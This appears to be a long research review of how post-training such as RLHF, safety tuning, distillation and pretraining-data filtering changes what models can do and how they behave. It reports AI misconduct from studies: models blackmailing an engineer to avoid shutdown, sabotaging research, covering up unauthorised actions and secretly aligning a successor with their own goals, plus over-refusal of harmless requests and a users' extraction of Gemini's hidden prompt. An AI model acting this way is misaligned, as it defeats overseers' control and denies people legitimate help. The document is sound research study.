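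These results are good evidence that the model learned something general, but the artificial first stage allows another explanation. Thousands of examples with one function each may have taught the model to stop after one function. Llama 3.1 could presumably follow two instructions in a row before that, so the second stage may have partly restored an old ability. Repeating the experiment with some unrelated two-step tasks in the first stage would help distinguish between the two explanations.

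In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen and could inspect every step. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at the basic rules, then began to merge several steps into single valid shortcuts, which it reused on new problems. It solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successes instead improved performance early but then stalled, and produced many invalid shortcuts.

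The main result also held when Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. Strong reweighting could produce a difference of that size. The learned shortcuts also worked with new variables, and in one pattern that training had never required, which is better evidence that the model learned a new procedure.

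### When combining skills fails

Other studies found that reinforcement learning did not teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but they almost always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training problems, none of which rewarded combining skills. Their own model also failed on chains of functions when it had practised only single functions.

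*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the results of Yuan and colleagues. It used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next, and applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but otherwise did not improve, even though it could solve each part and the training rewarded combining them. The length of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model could often solve when given many attempts. A model that has never seen a chain may almost never complete one of three to five parts, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no correct answers to reward.

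Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using short programs that transform grids. A handful of fine-tuning examples that could not be solved by a shortcut was enough to teach a model to combine operations, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not teach it to do so. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who found gains on longer chains, though the difference in tasks may explain the conflict.

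On ordinary mathematics, practice with combined problems helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model then scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These are success rates for single attempts, and the models already solved many of the chains, so the gains may be mostly in reliability.

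### Qu's experiments

Qu varied the starting point to test whether the result of reinforcement learning depends on which whole solutions and component skills a model already has. The task used two operations on five-digit numbers. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Every test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G.

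Qu prepared six versions of each of three small models. Some were trained only on F, and others on both operations separately. Some of each group were then trained on 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. All versions went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" figures are averages of three runs.

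| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

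The fourth row shows that having both skills is not enough. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when tested separately, but none solved a combined problem in 9,600 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, did learn, because it had a few successes for the training to reward. Its training records show that before training it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

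Success on a few problems can also spread to others during reinforcement learning. After 300 combined examples, the version of Qwen3-1.7B that had learned only F solved about 3% of the test problems in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 38%, so it had previously failed every attempt on most of the problems it could now solve. Success also spread between prompts when image models learned to place objects to the left or right of each other.

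Qu's test of component skills worked less well. The models that had seen G only inside combined examples scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A researcher relying on that test would have concluded that these models lacked a necessary skill and would not benefit from reinforcement learning.

### Why the studies can all be right

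Reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can solve when the model succeeds often enough to earn some rewards but still fails on many related problems. Yue and colleagues' base models earned plenty of rewards but had less room to improve. Given 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B already solved 69% of the competition problems and 96% of an easier set, and it could learn almost nothing from the problems it could not solve. Yuan and colleagues' model earned rewards because it could often solve pairs of functions when given many attempts, and it had room to improve because it almost never solved long chains. Bansal and colleagues' early copies were in a similar position on school mathematics. Two of Qu's models had everything left to learn on combined problems but earned no rewards.

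The starting point does not explain every disagreement. Ma and Anand found no deeper combinations even when fine-tuning had prepared the model, and the results of longer training conflict. The maximum number of attempts also varies between studies, from 32 to 1,024, so the same ability might count as new in one study and old in another.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. In autumn 2026, much stronger models proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The models could not have copied that proof from their training data, but the proof alone does not show whether pretraining, reinforcement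 learning or the search for the proof contributed most.

To find out, researchers would need access to the base model behind such a system, so they could give it the same problem, tools and amount of computation. If the base model found a proof, reinforcement learning would mainly have made an existing ability more reliable. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model with all the necessary skills might still never finish a long proof. Qu's test, which supplies the first steps of a solution, would be more informative.

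## Can alignment training reduce what a model can do?

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made language models more reliable, but the models solved fewer problems when given hundreds of attempts. Alignment training can also lower a model's scores. When it does, the model may have lost an ability, its outputs may have become so similar that extra attempts add little, or it may refuse tasks it can still do.

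Researchers can test whether a model has lost an ability by giving the versions from before and after alignment training many attempts at the same tasks, with several wordings and with worked examples in the prompt. If the later version still fails where the earlier one succeeds, and a little retraining does not restore the ability, it is probably gone. They can test for reduced variety by generating many outputs from one prompt, measuring how much these differ, and checking how quickly pass@k rises with k. To test whether the model is declining tasks it can do, they can count refusals separately from wrong answers, then reword the request or examine the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers when it refuses.

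### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of alignment training the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

alignment tax = score on general tests before alignment training − score afterwards.

This definition covers all three effects, because a refusal and a forgotten fact lower the score equally.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured the alignment tax on InstructGPT. The table shows scores for the largest version (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included worked examples.

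| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also kept training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, which added a third term to the RLHF objective:

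γ × average log-probability of pretraining text.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. To reduce these losses, the paper mixed more training on pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. It used eight pretraining examples for every answer that the model generated in training, and set γ, the weight on the pretraining term, to 27.8. This removed most of the losses, and raters liked the answers about as much as before.

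A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. For the 1.3-billion-parameter version, Ouyang and colleagues raised β, the penalty's weight, to 100 times its usual value, but the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which were mostly customers' requests in English, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require.

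Some of the remaining alignment tax depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, the version with pretraining text scored 15.2 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With examples, the gap was only two points, so the model had kept most of the ability. DROP's score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence can score worse than a bare number. The version without pretraining text stayed well behind GPT-3 even with examples. This is better evidence of lost ability, although these tests allowed only one attempt per question.

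Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax partly for safety reasons. If alignment makes a model worse at useful tasks, people have an incentive to use unaligned models instead.

### Safety training and reasoning

A more recent case concerns reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. The training made five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of this set put the same kind of short, fixed reasoning before every refusal, and the other used long reasoning. Accuracy in the table is the average over three tests of mathematics and science, and both columns are percentages.

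| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, trained on refusals with short reasoning | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B, trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model's accuracy fell below its level before the reasoning training. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. The model may have learned to think briefly about everything, since it seems unlikely that 1,000 refusals erased so much mathematical skill. Supplying the first lines of a long solution, or asking for longer working, would help show whether the skill was still there.

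The loss in capability also varied between models. Training on refusals with long reasoning lowered the score of a version of Qwen-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but its harmful answers fell only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results establish it for small sets of refusals used alone, and InstructGPT's recovery is a reason to think that mixing refusals with reasoning problems might help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one reduces the other.

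### Facts that tuned models stop giving

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tried to distinguish facts a model has lost from facts it can still produce but doesn't choose as its answer. They asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions for the areas of 100 places and sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question. They counted how often the most common answer was correct to within 5%, and how often any of the answers was correct, which they call the ceiling. The table gives both as percentages.

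| Model | Most common answer correct (base → tuned) | Correct answer appears at all (base → tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 → 59 | 95 → 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 → 37 | 84 → 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 → 64 | 82 → 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 → 63 | 90 → 87 |

Many correct answers disappeared from the two Gemma 3 models' samples, while in the other two models most still appeared but less often. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size, so the loss seems to depend on how Google tuned each model. The chat format did not cause the loss, because the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 58% when it received the same unfinished sentences as the base model.

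A dozen samples cannot establish Khalil and Mourad's conclusion that the tuned model lost facts. If tuning makes a model repeat its most likely answer, a correct answer that ranks second may never appear, and the measured ceiling falls even though the model still has the fact. Several hundred attempts with more random sampling would be a stronger test. The comparison also includes every other change between the base and tuned versions, so it does not isolate the effect of training on preferences.

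*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found a drop when it compared base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6% for Mistral-7B and from 45.9% to 37.9% for Qwen3-8B. The tuned models' confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely. For Qwen3-8B, the average gap between the two grew from about 4 points to 40.

### Loss of variety in image models

When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the model's pictures collapsed into a single style. Adding the penalty kept the pictures varied and lowered the average PickScore by only 0.10. By PickScore's own formula, a user would choose the higher-scoring of two pictures that far apart 52.5% of the time, so without the penalty the model lost its variety for very little gain in predicted preference. The evidence for the collapse is a set of example pictures, not a measurement of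 diversity, but they show the difference clearly.

A taste reward can do this because the reweighting formula multiplies each output's probability by e^(reward/β). If the original model draws two styles equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the favoured style would appear 60% of the time with β = 0.25 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.02. With no penalty, the model would maximise its reward by drawing only that style. A right-or-wrong reward gives all correct pictures the same score, so their relative probabilities don't change. In the GenEval and lettering runs, reward hacking mainly damaged picture quality instead.

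A model that always draws in one style by default may still draw in others when the prompt names them. Asking for the missing styles would show whether alignment training had removed the model's ability to draw them or only changed its default.

### Guidance and distillation also narrow outputs

Classifier-free guidance has a narrowing effect similar to that of preference training. In the September 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, strong guidance did better when the model drew one image per prompt, but weaker guidance did better when it drew many. In five of six comparisons, a guidance scale of 7 left more prompts unsolved in every attempt than a scale of 1 did. Moderate guidance did not always have this drawback. On GenEval 2, FLUX.1-dev did best at a scale of 3.5 however many images it drew.

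The same study examined distillation, which for image models usually means training a faster "student" to imitate a slower "teacher". The student needs only a few denoising steps, often with 10 to 50 times fewer network computations. Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using up to 256 images per prompt. With one image per prompt, every student scored higher than its teacher, but in 16 of the 20 comparisons the teacher overtook the student as the number of images grew.

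On GenEval 2, Z-Image failed to produce a mostly correct picture in 256 attempts for 1.1% of prompts, while its faster student, Z-Image-Turbo, failed for 16.8%. The automatic judge's errors were too rare to explain the gap. The students' pictures were also more alike than their teachers'. On three prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its student both always drew correctly, the teacher's pictures were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's by a CLIP-based measure.

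The four exceptions all came from one student, LCM-SDXL, which had learned to follow the teacher's denoising path in fewer steps. To test whether the training objective was the reason, the researchers trained several four-step students from FLUX.1-dev, using the same pictures and network design. A student trained to follow a shortened version of the teacher's path kept its variety and did better than the teacher at up to 64 images. Students trained to make their finished pictures resemble the teacher's pictures or real ones did well when allowed one image, but less well compared with the teacher when allowed many.

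One common objective of the second kind minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). Suppose the teacher draws two layouts equally often and the student draws only one. The divergence is

1 × log(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.69,

which is a small price for dropping half of the possible pictures. With the two models in the opposite order, the divergence would be infinite, because the student never draws something that the teacher often does. The penalty in RLHF also puts the model being trained first, so it too discourages strange new outputs more strongly than it protects old ones.

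Guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt and this kind of distillation saves time, but neither is alignment training. Narrowing can happen whenever a method favours a good typical output over a wide range of outputs, so narrowing alone is not evidence that a model has gone through alignment training.

### Sameness in language models

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured a similar narrowing in text by asking the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions. It sampled ten answers per question from each model and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring words. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model.

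Shared wording is a rough measure because two answers can state the same fact in different words, so some of the base model's variety may have been only in phrasing. Repeating an answer is harmless when the answer is correct, but it weakens a common check for invented answers, which involves asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning.

The sameness in models' outputs may start before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measured models after each stage of post-training and found that their outputs were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning.

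### Declining to use an ability

A model can refuse a question even when it has information about the answer. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) studied models that refused to answer questions from opinion surveys. They recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the permitted answers at the moment of refusal, and compared these with how people in 16 countries had answered. On sensitive questions, the withheld answers matched the surveys slightly better than the answers that models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

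That difference is small, and the refused questions were different from the answered ones. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Over three stages of post-training, OLMo-32B's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.599 to 0.667. And when Zahraei and colleagues removed an internal signal linked to refusal, models answered questions they had previously refused without any retraining, so they had not lost the ability to answer them.

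Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and its rate depends heavily on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on the benign prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. There were only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so the exact rates are uncertain. Across the full set, which also included riskier prompts, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time. One alternative framing of the same set raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. That increase cannot reflect a loss of biological knowledge, because only the framing changed.

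Newer Claude models seldom refuse when tested on broader sets of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reports very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias.

Many of Fable 5's refusals come from outside the main model. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes separate classifiers that flag requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Similarly, a filter rejected DALL-E 2's "tug-of-war" prompt, not the image model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the same publisher, reports that in tests by Artificial Analysis, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable 5's place. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100%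 of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither set measures what Fable 5 could do on the blocked questions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that wrongly blocked requests were less common with Fable 5.1.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew people of varied ethnicities even when the prompt implied otherwise. Requests for German soldiers from 1943 produced images of Black and Asian people in uniform. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

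Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Image generators had often shown only one type of person, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a range. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

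Raghavan did not specify what the tuning consisted of. Users had got Gemini to output what appeared to be hidden instructions to add genders and ethnicities to requests for pictures of people when the user had not mentioned them. If those instructions were genuine, the chatbot rewrote the prompt before passing it to the image model, Imagen 2. Imagen 2 may then have drawn exactly what the rewritten prompt described, in which case a test comparing the picture with the user's words would have wrongly attributed the mismatch to Imagen 2. Sending the user's original prompt straight to Imagen 2 would have shown whether the mismatch came from the rewriting or from the image model.

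## Can alignment be trained in before post-training?

With Gemini, Google tried to change which people an existing image system drew. OpenAI had earlier changed DALL-E 2's training images. The superficial alignment hypothesis is roughly that pretraining gives a language model only its abilities, and later training gives it its values. If so, changing the pretraining data would affect what the model could do but not how it tended to behave. Researchers can test this by changing only the pretraining data.

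### Filtering the pictures for DALL-E 2

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI tried to keep DALL-E 2 from drawing graphic violence or sexual content. The company trained classifiers to find such pictures and removed them before training the model. It began with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then had people label pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, even if that meant removing many harmless ones, because teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

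To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, its earlier image model, with the same settings, one on all the pictures and the other on the filtered set. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit or graphic content on request, but filtering also changed which people appeared in the images. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, while the filtered copy produced almost only men.

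OpenAI suspected two causes. Pictures of women on the web may be sexualised more often, and the classifiers may have been biased themselves. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions both again. To check how far the filters had shifted the data, OpenAI counted words in the captions. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI gave no matching figures for the share of women in the generated pictures.

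The remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Only a third of the remaining pictures show dogs, but counting the training error on each dog twice restores the balance. To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered sets, and had it guess which set each came from. If P is the probability it gives to the unfiltered set, the picture's weight is

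weight = P / (1 − P).

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered set, so P = 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For cats, P is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. OpenAI kept this classifier weak on purpose, because a strong one might learn the filter's exact rule. Every surviving picture would then get the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect.

After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered copy behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias. In the weighted captions, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequency. The weights reversed only the filter's side effect, since the unfiltered copy had also favoured men. OpenAI later added a technique to DALL-E 2 that worked outside the training data. It applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving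 race or gender. With this technique, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

OpenAI also changed the training data to stop its models from copying. When it generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from the training set, a few hundred were copies of training pictures, and all of these had near-duplicates in the data. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the rest copied nothing when given the same prompts, and human evaluators slightly preferred its pictures to the original model's.

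### Did removing nudity harm Stable Diffusion's drawing of bodies?

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Users complained that the model drew people badly, and many blamed the lack of nudes. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later and said that the original one had greatly reduced the number of people in the data. The model may therefore have drawn people badly because it had seen fewer of them, whether or not the missing pictures were nudes. In 2024, users made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium after it drew women lying on grass with tangled limbs.

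So far, the claim about nudity is a plausible guess based on user reports. The users' pictures show that the models could fail badly, but not how often, because people tend to share the worst results. They don't show why either, because version 2.0 also had a different text encoder from version 1. OpenAI's comparison of two GLIDE models had the right design, but its published results cover explicit content and gender, not anatomy. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with nudes and one with the same number of clothed people in their place, and have people count errors in the bodies each model draws.

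### Removing dangerous knowledge from text

There is better evidence for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, to test whether leaving out text related to biological weapons would leave the models without that knowledge. The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A gentler version, used in the final stage, passed such documents to a classifier that could keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

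The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

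If a model's knowledge is only suppressed, a little retraining tends to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

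This difference suggests that filtering prevents a model from gaining the knowledge, while later training mostly suppresses it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports the claim about later training. It examined models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

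The filtered models lacked the dangerous information but could still use it when someone supplied it. They did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the filtered subjects, but this brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

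Filtering also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. A 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* tries to avoid this by confining such knowledge to separate language-model modules that can be switched on or off.

Filtering seems to work less well against bad conduct. Other researchers had found that removing toxic and harmful text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model may also need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

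### Adding text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model behaves like the AI systems described in its pretraining text. They compared O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, after a new final stage of pretraining, with three others of the same size and design. For one, they filtered out most text about AI. For the other two, they kept that text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted badly for one model and well for the other. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

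The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows what percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

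| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had almost no preference, and the documents about bad behaviour did not give it a clear preference for misaligned actions. The documents about good behaviour had a large effect and worked much better than filtering. Their effect carried over fully to the questions without matching documents. Tice and colleagues point out that many of these documents describe an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen almost no such choices.

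All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one, which fits the idea that training on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to train away.

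Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training also worked. It gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout, and used about a tenth as many added tokens. The alignment tax averaged two to four percentage points across seven ability tests. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of that loss may be due to chance.

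Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models were too weak to be tested on long tasks. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not AI systems seeking power. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's choices, but it does not show that the shift would survive the training of a leading commercial model.

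### What carried over in Claude's training

Anthropic's researchers tested similar documents on much stronger models. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that models from several developers sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it was chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

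The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
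| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | 30 | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped only a little until the answers also explained why the action was right. In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only advised, yet this data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with 1/28 as much text. The quality of the advice also mattered. Most of the difference came from a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and without this step the rate was 19%.

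Training on near copies of a test can make a problem harder to detect without solving it. Such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the matching test but did not improve results on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. The advice data gave the best overall result on an older version of that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

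The effect of training on documents also carried over to the test. The researchers trained a base model on text about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well, few of which resembled the test. After some general chat training, its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns later. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

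Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

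The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fixed behavior only on the matching test, and they had to try many datasets to find ones that did more. Their audits cover a limited set of situations, while Lindsey was also considering how models behaved in real use. But post-training can also have broader effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed post-training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers already knew how to measure these problems, which is a considerable advantage.

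### One training objective, several effects

O'Brien's and Tice's base models all learned by predicting the next token. Leaving out some documents kept a model from learning about dangerous biology, and adding others changed which actions a model chose. During training, a model predicts sentences about how AI assistants behave just as it predicts any other text. But when it later writes the assistant's part, what it has learned about assistants affects how it behaves.

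Dividing training by stage therefore puts similar kinds of training in different classes. Tice and colleagues' documents would count as capability training, although they slightly lowered ability scores and cut misaligned choices by four-fifths on the questions they matched. Kutasov and colleagues' stories would count as alignment training because the model was trained on them after pretraining had finished. If Anthropic had mixed the same stories into the last part of pretraining, they would have counted as capability training, even though the text and objective would have been the same and the effect probably similar.

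## Where does the line between capability and alignment lie?

Dividing training by stage can put the same text in different classes, and the timing of a training run does not show what the run changed. The division is still convenient. Anyone with the training records can apply it, and most of what a language model knows does come from pretraining.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* separates capability training from alignment training by whether the signal comes from an automatic check or from human preferences. This division comes closer to what developers want to achieve. An automatic check can reward a solution that no rater would have thought of, while human preferences keep a model close to what people like. But many qualities can be judged either way. For example, a person or an object detector can check whether a dog is to the left of a tie, and the model may learn the same thing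 from either.

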